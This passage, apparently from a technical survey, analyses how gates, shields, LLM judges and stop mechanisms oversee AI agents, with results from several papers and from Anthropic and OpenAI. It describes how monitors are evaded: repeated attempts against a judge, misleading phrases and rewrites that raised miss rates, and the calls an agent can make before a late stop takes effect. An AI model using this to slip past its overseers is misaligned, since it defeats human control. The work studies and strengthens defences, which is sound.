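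Komenda and Masopust let the supervisors communicate instead. Each supervisor receives reports of some events that only others can see, enough that the group satisfies coobservability by construction. In the example, the database gateway would report every read to the mail gateway, and the report has to arrive before the mail gateway decides about the next email.

### Shields that track possible states

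Reinforcement learning researchers, who study agents that learn by trial and error, apply the same ideas to shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks the set of states the system could be in, called the belief support. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could result is winning, meaning that some strategy from there avoids all forbidden states and reaches the goal with probability one.

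Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never occur in reality. If the agent must also reach a goal, the set of transitions has to be exact. Deciding whether a winning strategy exists is EXPTIME-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem.

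Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as crossing a field of traps with an uncertain starting position. The table shows how many episodes ended in a violation for one learning method, averaged over the tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
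| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that trained with a shield until it was suddenly removed had learned to rely on it. Removing the shield gradually worked much better but did not prevent every violation. Giving an agent the state estimate without the shield did not make it safe either, because the estimate describes where the agent may be now and not where an action could lead.

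The agents stayed safe but did not succeed quickly. In a task where the agent must escape from a faster robot, an agent choosing at random reached the exit about 1 percent of the time without the shield and 8 percent with it. At one point, the shield blocked two directions, and the agent scanned to find the robot. Actions like this scan shrink the estimate and can unblock moves, as the audit does for the database agent.

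*Splitting the model.* *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a task into smaller overlapping models, such as the four quarters of a grid, to reduce the exponential amount of computation. Each part gets its own shield, and the agent may take an action only if every shield permits it. The paper proves that the combined shields never let the agent enter a forbidden state, provided the parts cover the whole task.

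| Task | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for partial shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, smallest | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The largest model of stated size that the partial shields handled has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield handled. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the task, which is more than these figures show. For a still larger task, the program could not build the full model. Agents with partial shields had no violations. They completed 75 percent of runs during training, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached 95 percent afterwards.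 The researchers chose the divisions by hand, and a task whose parts interact heavily may have no good division.

*Weighing the possibilities.* A shield that only lists possible states treats a state that is 49 percent likely the same as one that is 0.01 percent likely. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) show in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this can leave an agent with no permitted actions. Their shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state and permits an action if the worst-case probability that the action is safe is at least a threshold β.

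Their worked example has two states, which could stand for "no data read" and "data read". Before a new observation, the probability of the first state is between 0.4 and 0.6. The observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of the first state is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54,

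and the highest is 27/31 ≈ 0.87. If email is safe only in the first state, the shield permits it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

This shield allows some risk at every step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that a run of H steps stays safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the smallest probability that an action approved for the true state keeps the system safe. The bound holds with a chosen level of confidence in the data behind the ranges. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the bound falls to 36 percent after 20 steps and 8 percent after 50.

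They compared five shields on simulated tasks. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway. Obstacle has 50 states but only three different observations. A run "failed" if it reached an unsafe state, and it got "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The table gives percentages of 200 runs, with each adjustable shield set to the threshold that produced the fewest failures.

| What the shield uses | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
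|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5 | 91.5 | about 1–2 | about 98–99 |
| Set of possible states, as in the 2022 shield | – | nearly all | about 1–2 | about 98–99 |
| One probability for each state | 35.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 52 |
| A sample of possible probabilities | 26.5 | 26.5 | 8 | 86 |
| Full range of probabilities | 25.5 | 21.5 | 6 | 80 |

On TaxiNet, the set-based shield found no safe strategy and blocked nearly every run from the first step. Using the full range of probabilities made about half the runs both safe and complete, but a quarter still failed. On a pole-balancing task, where each observation almost identifies the state, every shield the researchers could run kept 97 to 99 percent of runs safe. The full-range method was too slow for that task and for the largest one.

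Probabilities are harder to justify for a language-model agent's actions, because an injected instruction can make a normally rare action certain. A list of possible states does not depend on how often each action occurs.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent in a group its own shield, and the shields cannot communicate. The agents move on a grid, see only nearby cells, and must never enter the same cell. Each shield tracks the situations that fit its agent's observations and offers only actions that are safe in all of them.

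The agents choose independently, so every combination of actions the shields allow must be safe. Suppose two agents want to enter the same cell and only one may go. The shields can let the first agent choose between going and waiting while the second must wait, or the reverse. They cannot give both agents the choice, because both might go. Yang and Yoshida's program uses a fixed rule to pick a largest safe set of options, so all the local shields reach the same result without exchanging messages.

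Memory can partly make up for missing observations. In one of their examples, two agents' observations stay the same throughout the run, so a shield that uses only the current observation cannot guide them. A shield that also counts steps can take them through a fixed sequence of safe moves until both reach their targets.

In the main experiment, agents chose at random among the permitted actions. The rows with a shield are for the less restrictive of two designs.

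| Agents on a 4 × 4 grid | Viewing distance | Collisions | No safe action to offer | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2, with shields | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2, with shields | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2, with shields | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3, no shield | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3, with shields | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
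| 3, with shields | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The shields prevented every collision at every viewing distance, so seeing farther only let the agents do more. The more restrictive design never ran out of safe actions, but mostly because it kept agents in place. With it, two agents reached their targets in only about 5 percent of runs, even when they could see two cells away.

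## When the overseer misjudges an action

A gate can hold an email and process its full text but still make the wrong decision, because it may be unclear whether the text contains personal data. This problem differs from a hidden event, such as a database read that the harness misses but a log can reveal. The email is already fully visible, but the gate has no reliable way to tell whether the event is *email with personal data* or *email without personal data*.

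Supervisory control assumes that the supervisor always identifies events correctly. In the proofs, the supervisor permits an event σ after a trace s because sσ is in K̄. If a classifier labels a harmful email harmless, the supervisor permits σ but a different event, σ′, occurs, and sσ′ may not be in K̄. The supervisor's record of past events is then also wrong, so its later decisions can be wrong even when the later labels are right.

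The exact theory can handle such errors only by assuming the worst case. If an email with personal data could receive either label, a safe gate must refuse email under both. A designer who wants the agent to send email must therefore accept some probability of a violation.

Software can check some rules exactly, such as Ray's daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. A rule against emailing personal data needs a judge, usually a language model, that gives each proposal a risk score. The gate blocks a proposal if its score reaches a threshold θ, and it can err in two ways:

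- The miss rate β is the share of violations that the gate allows.
- The false-block rate α is the share of harmless proposals that it blocks.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless proposals.

### The best possible trade-off

Suppose a judge gives only three scores, distributed as follows.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
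| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

Blocking emails with high scores stops 70 percent of violations and only 5 percent of harmless emails. Blocking medium scores as well stops another 25 percent of each, and blocking low scores stops almost only harmless emails. A gate that may miss at most 10 percent of violations should block every high score and a random 80 percent of medium scores, which stops 5 + 20 = 25 percent of harmless emails. Any other rule that stops as many violations would have to block lower-scoring emails in place of some of these, and that blocks more harmless emails for each violation stopped.

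This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which Ray's Theorem 2 applies to gates. For each miss rate β, let roc(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with the available information, however it combines or processes that information. The best rule compares how likely a proposal's information would be if the proposal were a violation with how likely it would be if the proposal were harmless. It blocks the proposals with the highest ratios of the first likelihood to the second, and may decide at random whether to block those exactly at the cutoff.

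The theorem's limit depends on what counts as the information. If the information is the judge's score, no threshold can beat that score's curve, but a stronger model reading the same email may produce a better score. If it is the email's full text, the curve limits every model, though nobody knows where that curve lies.

Additional information can't make the best possible rule worse, because that rule could ignore it, but it can make a particular judge worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

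Theorem 2 also assumes a fixed stream of proposals, which an agent that reacts to refusals does not produce.

### How small errors accumulate

Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and both stages together blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes, the first stage alone missed 6.6 percent, and both stages together missed 17 percent.

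To see what such rates mean for a long task, suppose that 200 calls reach the classifier and that each is a violation with probability q = 1 percent. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration. A violation gets past the gate at any given step with probability qβ. If the steps are independent, the probability that at least one gets through in H steps is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

| Gate | Miss rate | False-block rate | Tasks with at least one violation | Harmless calls blocked per task |
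|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 87% | 0 |
| First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 12% | 17 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 29% | 0.8 |

To keep the risk per task at 5 percent, the gate would need a miss rate of about 2.6 percent. The 17 percent figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent.

The base rate of violations matters as much as the classifier. If only one call in 1,000 is a violation, the risk per task with both stages falls to 3 percent, but only about one block in six stops a real violation, compared with two in three at the higher base rate.

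An attacker who controls the agent can make every action an attack, which raises the base rate to 100 percent. The probability that at least one of H attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ, where β is the overseer's miss rate. With a miss rate of 17 percent, that probability is 43 percent for three attempts. Claude Code limits the number of attempts by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

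These calculations assume that violations are independent of one another and that the classifier's errors are too, but real errors often aren't. If the agent repeats an identical call, the classifier will probably make the same decision, so the chance of success stays closer to 17 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A classifier that makes this mistake once may repeat it throughout a task.

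Without independence, the risk can't exceed Hqβ, the sum of the risks at each step. That sum is 34 percent in the example with both stages. The risk can be much lower if the errors cluster in a few tasks.

### A certificate that holds on average

A designer rarely knows a judge's true miss rate. Ray's Theorem 4 uses a method called conformal risk control to choose a threshold from a sample of known violations. Let n be the number of violations in the sample and τ the highest acceptable miss rate for one step. The designer calculates

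k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score in the sample. With 99 violations and a target of 5 percent, k is 5, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation.

The proof assumes only that the new violation and those in the sample are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new violation's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the lowest five, which happens with a probability of at most 5 percent. This bound holds however the scores are distributed, even if the judge is poor.

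To keep the total risk of an H-step task to at most δ, Ray sets τ = δ/H and adds up the risks of the steps. This does not require errors at different steps to be independent. In a simulation of 20-step tasks with a target of 5 percent, 4.9 percent of tasks had a violation.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states for the general method. A designer has only one sample, which may produce a higher miss rate than the target. With 19 violations and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. There is about a 14 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 score above the lowest-scoring tenth of all violations, in which case the gate's true miss rate exceeds 10 percent. The guarantee also averages over kinds of violation, so the gate could miss every leak of medical data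 if such leaks are rare in the sample.

A gate can also meet the certificate by blocking everything. If (n + 1)τ is less than 1, then k is zero, no score is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the gate refuses every proposal. Small samples have this effect because the proof in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. When the loss is at most 1, that case alone contributes 1/(n + 1) to the average. If this exceeds the target, good performance on the sample cannot compensate.

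At a target of 5 percent for a single step, the designer needs at least 19 known violations to avoid this. For a task of 200 steps, the target per step falls to 0.025 percent and the minimum rises to 3,999. Ray also offers a version that treats each whole task as one case, which again needs only 19. This version requires the recorded tasks to be exchangeable with future ones, including in how the agent responds to the gate.

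### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. Ninety-seven were users' tasks, which counted as harmless, and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The judges received only the instruction, without the preceding conversation or tool results.

The probability that a judge scored a random violation above a random harmless instruction ranged from 66 to 86 percent. Larger models were not consistently better. Ray had chosen Gemma-2-9B as the reference judge in advance. It scored 81 percent, and no other judge was reliably better. The test could typically detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so this result does not show that the judges are equally good.

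Ray then divided the instructions in half 500 times, each time setting thresholds on one half and testing them on the other, then swapping the halves. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, all 23 gates blocked every instruction, because that target requires at least 19 violations for setting the threshold and each half contained at most 18. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma's gate missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. With a target of 20 percent, it missed about 14 percent of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26 percent, so the data did not confirm that it met the target.

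With a better judge, a gate can block fewer harmless calls at the same target. On an easier set of 60 labeled tool calls, with a target of 10 percent, a gate blocked 58 percent of harmless calls with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 3 percent with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

The AgentDojo results may also understate what the judges can do. An attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request when nothing indicates that it came from an attacker, and judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with Ray's labels. In a separate test, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction. The instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output, which carries no authority, in the other. Three judges received the same context, but only the largest used it well. The 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorized version as riskier 97 percent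 of the time, counting ties as half. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so 56 percent of the time, and the 0.5-billion-parameter judge did no better than chance.

### Rewriting what the judge reads

Exchangeability fails if an attacker writes text to mislead the judge. Ray tested this by adding one short, misleading phrase, fixed in advance, to each of the 35 violations. The phrase changed the text that the judge read but not the underlying instruction or its correct label. The miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Gemma's rose from 23 to 80 percent. For the other three judges, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

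Let η̄ be the largest increase in the miss rate, at any threshold, that the attacker's rewrites can cause. Ray's Theorem 5 limits the risk per task to δ + Hη̄. If the target δ is 10 percent, the task has one step (H = 1) and η̄ is 20 percentage points, the bound is 30 percent. A designer who knows η̄ can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η̄, but in this example that target is −10 percent, so the gate would have to block everything. Testing more rewrites can only give a lower bound on η̄. Finding an upper bound for rewrites that preserve a text's meaning remains an open problem.

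Adding a second judge helps only if the two miss different violations. Suppose each misses 10 percent and the gate blocks whatever either one flags. The combined miss rate is 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same cases. Ray selected 34 violations that judges normally flagged and tried 12 rewrites on them. For 41 percent of the violations, a single rewrite got past both a 32-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter judge.

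Developers can make a classifier harder to mislead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. These rates apply to Apollo's attacks, and a new attacker could find different ones.

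### Rules that need no judge

Many rules avoid the problem because they don't depend on what a text means. Ray's limit on transfers uses only the recipient, the amount and the date. An attacker can rewrite the message that accompanies a transfer, but the amount still counts toward the limit. The same is true of rules about the order of calls, the number of approvals and the owner of an account.

In the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues examined, the share of requirements that code could enforce ranged from 34 of 57 for medical records to 17 of 18 for in-car assistants. Most of the remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information or common sense. The shares would probably be lower elsewhere, because the researchers chose the customer-service and in-car benchmarks for their precise rules, and language models wrote the medical rules after being asked for verifiable ones.

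A designer can sometimes replace a judgment with an exact check. One customer-service rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a model has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would first have to learn the required word. The harness can also display its own confirmation request before a cancellation, so that nobody has to judge whether an earlier message amounted to consent.

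An exact check can still depend on a fallible judgment made earlier, as when MENTOR's labeling model misreads a request. Similarly, software can count approvals without error, but the reviewer may approve something harmful. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6 percent refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, so a formula with a constant miss rate would not describe them well. They were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own projects.

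### A classifier and a state-based check

Gu and Zhu compared the two approaches in a simulation of the release agent. A script normally proposed the correct next step. An injected instruction made it propose the rollout immediately, with a probability that Gu and Zhu varied from 0 to 50 percent. When this didn't happen, the script had a 15 percent chance of proposing a legitimate step two places too early. Gu and Zhu ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and counted how many started a rollout without approval.

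- With no gate, every proposal went ahead, and unauthorized rollouts became more common as injections did.
- The classifier missed either 10 or 30 percent of injected proposals and never blocked a legitimate one. It reduced unauthorized rollouts, but about 15 percent of episodes still had one when there were no injections at all. In these episodes, the script had proposed the rollout early by itself, in place of the review request.
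- The state-based check refused every rollout without an approval, whatever the reason for the proposal. There were no unauthorized rollouts at any setting, and every task finished. The check also refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per episode.

The comparison favors the state-based check because the only violation counted is a step out of order, which that check is designed to detect. Gu and Zhu assumed a classifier that looks only for injections; one that also received the history of approvals might stop some premature rollouts. The script always continued with the next step after a refusal, which a language model may not do. The simulation also left out incidents and failed checks, and it cannot show how often an injection would succeed against a real model.

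The state-based check also does not cover the contents of a permitted call, such as an email address the attacker chose. Gu and Zhu leave the contents to a separate validator, which they do not analyze. When a rule depends on what the contents mean, that validator will often have to be a fallible judge.

Exact checks can make the harness less reliant on such a judge. If a counter limits the agent to ten emails and only emails need a judgment, the earlier formula with q = 1 percent and β = 17 percent gives a risk of 1.7 percent per task, compared with 29 percent for 200 judged calls. The same limit offers much less protection against an attacker who controls all ten emails. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one harmful email gets through is 84 percent.

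## Late stops, forced actions and recovery

A gate approves or refuses each call before it runs, so a slow gate delays calls but lets none through unchecked. Many overseers instead watch a run and order it to stop when they notice a problem. The agent keeps acting until the order takes effect, so its calls during this delay are uncontrollable for the overseer, even though a gate could have refused each of them.

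### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has an overseer of this kind for models in development. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the same limit in describing the safeguards that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

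The Chinese report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache in the system's permission check. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. To stop a job, they send its ID to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

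Suppose an agent makes a call every two seconds and has just made one when the stop order arrives. In the worst case, it can make 17 more calls, the last of them 34 seconds after the order. If the monitor also took 20 seconds to notice the problem, 27 calls could follow the first bad one. A program that the agent has already launched may run even longer, because cutting off the model's output does not by itself stop the program.

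A late stop can still enforce a rule that leaves a margin. Suppose the agent may delete at most 100 files, one per call. A gate can permit 100 deletions and refuse the next. An overseer whose stop order takes 17 calls to work has to give it right after the 83rd deletion, and will sometimes stop a run that would have ended after 90. In general, the overseer has to give the order while no sequence of 17 further calls could break the rule.

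If a single call can break the rule, as when an agent sends a private key to a stranger, there is no margin, so the designer needs to gate the call or make it impossible. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The missing connection prevents the harmful call, and the late stop limits the damage if that protection fails.

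### Shields with old information

An overseer can also be late because its information is old. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for a worst-case delay of δ steps. Such a shield has access to the state from δ steps ago and a queue of the actions taken since, but not to what the environment has done since then. It permits an action only if it can still keep the system safe afterwards, whatever the environment did, while also making every later decision with information that is δ steps old.

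The program first solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two. A state that is unsafe under a short delay is unsafe under any longer one, so the program removes it before the next round. This saves a lot of computation in practice, although the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the delay.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in a driving simulator with half-second steps. In one scenario, pedestrians could move up to a meter per step. With a three-step delay, the shield had to allow for a pedestrian up to three meters from the last observed position, so it braked earlier. In a scenario with two cars at an intersection, shields with longer delays also switched on and off more often, because the worst case they were built to handle often did not happen. The shields prevented every violation in both scenarios.

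Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 9, 34 and 119 seconds with delays of one, two and three steps. If the time kept growing by a factor of about 3.5 per step, a delay of 17 steps would take roughly 150 years. For a simple count like the number of deletions, a designer can work out the margin by hand, but for more complex rules, shortening the delay is usually better.

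When a shield has to replace an action, it can aim for states that tolerate the longest delay or for states that are the most steps away from danger. Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that both choices led to nearly the same number of interventions, and that distance from danger took less computation. In principle, the two measures can differ greatly. *Towards Responsible AI* constructs a game in which a state can tolerate an arbitrarily long delay while remaining a fixed number of steps from danger.

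### Getting in first

So far the overseer could only prevent events, but a harness can often also act itself, for instance by rolling back a deployment, revoking a credential or shutting down a machine. An event is forcible if the supervisor can make it happen before any other event that could occur at that moment, including uncontrollable ones. The supervisor must be able to ensure that the action comes first, not just insert it.

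Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, add the power to force events to the basic theory. Whether an event is forcible is separate from whether it is controllable. In their example, someone can force a plane to land within, say, 15 minutes, but nobody can prevent the landing, since the plane has to come down eventually.

At each point, their supervisor either disables events as before or forces one. A specification K is forcibly controllable if every trace s in K̄ meets at least one of these conditions:

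- Every uncontrollable event that can happen after s leads to a trace in K̄.
- Some forcible event f leads to a trace sf in K̄, and no event that is not forcible leads from s to a trace in K̄.

Without forcible events, only the original controllability condition remains. An uncontrollable event that would break the rule is tolerable if the supervisor can force another event to happen first. Forcing also pre-empts harmless events, so K cannot allow any unforcible event where the supervisor relies on forcing.

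Reniers and Cai prove that, for a nonempty K, a nonblocking supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if K is forcibly controllable. They also prove that any union of forcibly controllable sets is forcibly controllable. Suppose an uncontrollable event after s leads out of the union. It then leads out of every one of the original sets in which s can occur, so each of those sets must rely on forcing after s. Each allows a forcible event after s and no unforcible one, and the same is true of the union. Every rule therefore has a largest enforceable part, as in the theory without forcing.

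However, the supervisor can force only one event at a time. If either a rollback or a shutdown would prevent the violation, the largest part of the rule includes both continuations, but the supervisor must pick one. Reniers and Cai point out that among supervisors that have made this choice, there is generally no single least restrictive one.

A supervisor can also use forcing to enforce deadlines. In most versions of the theory with a clock, a forcible event pre-empts the next tick. Basin and colleagues' monitor could not enforce delivery within three time units because it could not stop the clock. A supervisor that can make the delivery itself could enforce this rule by delivering before the deadline.

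### A rollback that arrives in time

In the one-phase release agent, *start* was unsafe because a rollout could finish during a freeze, and a permitted abort might come too late to prevent this. Suppose the harness can force *roll back*, which leads from "In flight, frozen" to "Cancelled".

The computation again removes "Live in a freeze". *Finish* still leads there from "In flight, frozen", but the supervisor can force *roll back* before *finish* occurs, so "In flight, frozen" stays. "In flight" therefore stays too, and the supervisor can permit *start*. But forcing the rollback also pre-empts *thaw*. The supervisor has to cancel every rollout caught in a freeze, even if the freeze would have ended a minute later, whereas the two-phase rollout could wait.

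This works only if the rollback really comes first. Suppose the harness can force only the command to roll back, and the infrastructure needs time to carry it out. The command then leads to a new state, "Rolling back, frozen", where two uncontrollable events are possible. The rollback may complete, or the release may go live first. The removals now run as follows:

1. *Finish* leads from "Rolling back, frozen" to the forbidden state, so the computation removes "Rolling back, frozen".
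2. The forced command leads only to this removed state, so it no longer protects "In flight, frozen", which the computation removes as well.
3. An *incident* leads from "In flight" to "In flight, frozen", so "In flight" goes too, and the supervisor has to disable *start*.

Reniers and Cai's algorithm keeps a list of the states it saved by forcing, because it may later remove every state the forced events lead to. The uncontrollable event is then a threat again, and the saved state becomes unsafe.

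A slower rollout does not solve the problem, because an incident may still begin too late for the harness to cancel the rollout. If detecting an incident and cancelling take 35 seconds, the harness cannot stop a rollout when the incident begins with five seconds left. The freeze check therefore has to come at the last step, as in the two-phase rollout.

### Forcing with a partial view

In July 2026, Tong and Cai extended forcing to supervisors that do not see every event. They leave out disabling and study forcing alone. Their condition, forcing consistency, requires one set F(w) of forcible events for each observation w. For every trace s in K̄ that produces this observation:

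- if some event in F(w) is possible after s, K̄ must allow exactly those events of F(w) that are possible there;
- if none is possible, K̄ must allow everything that can happen after s.

Suppose the harness cannot see incidents, and *roll back* is possible throughout a rollout. After *start*, the designer wants the rollout to finish, but after *start, incident*, the harness has to force *roll back*. Both traces look the same to the harness, so they share one set F(w). If F(w) contains *roll back*, no rollout finishes, and if it doesn't, a release can go live during a freeze. So no supervisor can enforce exactly what the designer wants.

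Tong and Cai prove that a supervisor exists if and only if the plan is forcing consistent, but that the union of two forcing-consistent plans may not be. After the same observation, one safe plan may require the supervisor to force an event while another requires it to leave the plant alone. So there is generally no unique least restrictive supervisor, much as when a supervisor disables events and some events are hidden.

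### Holding events back

A harness can also hold a call that arrives at a bad moment and run it later. Renard, Falcone and colleagues study a monitor that can hold controllable events in this way in *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*. Uncontrollable events pass through immediately. The monitor never deletes an event, although it may hold one forever.

Their example is a shared storage device. A user may write only after logging in and while the device is unlocked. The monitor can delay only *write*.

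| Event received | Events the monitor passes on | Events it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| *log in* | *log in* | none |
| *lock* | *lock* | none |
| *write* | none | *write* |
| *unlock* | *unlock, write* | none |

The *write* came before the *unlock* but takes effect after it. Holding one event while others pass can change their order, and this breaks the usual transparency requirement that a monitor leave acceptable runs unchanged. Renard and colleagues replace transparency with compliance, which requires the monitor to keep the controllable events in order and pass on each uncontrollable event immediately.

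The monitor releases as many held events as it safely can. Before each release, it must check whether the events it still holds would let it return to an acceptable state after any possible sequence of uncontrollable events. Renard and colleagues prove that their monitor is optimal once the rule has become enforceable. If another compliant monitor released more at any step, some sequence of uncontrollable events could make it break the rule.

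The monitor may not be able to enforce the rule from the start. In the storage example, a *lock* before the first *log in* violates the rule, and the monitor cannot stop either event. It can guarantee the rule only once the user has logged in. In a version with a clock, a write must also wait two time units after the last *unlock*, so the monitor recalculates the release times whenever an uncontrollable event arrives.

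Releasing two events together is sometimes safe even when releasing only the first would not be. This assumes that no uncontrollable event can occur between them. A harness cannot assume this for two tool calls over a network, because the calls take time and an incident could begin between them.

For the two-phase release agent, the harness could hold a *publish* call during a freeze and run it after the thaw. The agent would not have to retry, but it would usually have to wait for the result.

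### Repairs that pass through unsafe states

If an uncontrollable event has already broken the rule, the agent may need several calls to repair the violation. Suppose a release has gone live during a freeze. One call moves half of the users back to the old version, and another moves the rest. The new release would still be live for the other half after the first call, so a gate that allows only calls leading to safe states blocks that call, and the violation continues. The gate should instead allow calls that make progress toward a safe state.

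Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, study this problem with language-model agents that operate a simulated power grid. Each run begins with overloaded lines. SiLR tries every proposed call on a copy of the simulator and gives one of three verdicts:

- PASS means that no line would remain overloaded.
- SAFE_PROGRESS means that some lines would remain overloaded, but no new line would be, and no overload would grow by more than a small tolerance, usually 5 percent.
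- FAIL covers everything else.

The harness runs calls with the first two verdicts. After a FAIL, the model can propose another call, up to three proposals per step.

A simpler gate could add up all the overloads and admit any call that lowers the total. Zhou and colleagues show that such a gate can admit a call that makes one overload worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and a call changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one line's overload nearly doubles.

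They prove that no single score avoids the problem. In one state, line A is overloaded by 2 units. In another, lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9 units. Under any score, one of these states is at least as good as the other, so a gate based on that score would allow a move in at least one direction. Moving from the first state to the second overloads line B, and moving from the second to the first more than doubles the overload on line A.

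The table shows how many runs ended with no overloaded line when Qwen3-14B operated the grid. The three selected scenarios are part of the full set of 24.

| What the gate admits | Three selected scenarios, 21 runs | All 24 scenarios, 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1 | – |
| Only calls that end all overloads | 0 | 0 |
| Calls that raise the total overload by at most 5% | 9 | 96 |
| Calls that overload no new line | 20 | 113 |
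| Calls with PASS or SAFE_PROGRESS | 21 | 120 |

The gate that admits only safe states could never succeed, because every scenario requires more than one action. The gate based on the total overload did much better on the full set than on the three selected scenarios. When it failed, it had usually admitted a call that lowered the total overload but left the agent stuck. In one such case, a conventional planning program could still repair the grid.

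Forbidding new overloads was enough for most repairs, and the limit on each line's overload mattered more for safety. Zhou and colleagues listed 42,410 physically unsafe actions in states that violated both voltage and line limits. The gate that only forbids new violations admitted 63 percent of these actions, gates based on a single score admitted 41 to 54 percent, and SiLR admitted none. The actions came from an exhaustive search, not from attacks by an agent, so these percentages do not show how often each gate would fail in use.

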